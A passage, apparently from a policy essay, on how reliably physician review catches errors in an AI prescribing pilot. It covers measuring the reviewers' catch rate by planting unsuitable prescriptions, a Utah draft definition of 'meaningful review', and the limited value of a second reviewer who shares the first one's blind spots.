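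Regulators or operators can also measure q by planting errors. If a company slips 20 unsuitable prescriptions into the first stage, where nothing reaches a patient without approval, and physicians stop 16 of them, q is roughly 0.8 and the bound after 100 patients is about 3.8%. Without such a test, nobody knows whether a clean record is due to a reliable system or inattentive reviewers.

In November 2026, Utah published draft legislation that addresses part of the problem. It defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before that output reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Reviews in the pilot's second and third stages would not qualify because they happen afterwards. The definition covers what a reviewer must look at, but a physician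 could meet it and still miss an error.

A second reviewer helps only if she catches errors that the first one misses. If two physicians each catch half of the errors and miss them independently, together they would catch three quarters, and the bound after 100 patients would be 4%. If both believe the same convincing but wrong recommendations, they would catch little more than one physician alone, and the bound would stay close to 6%.
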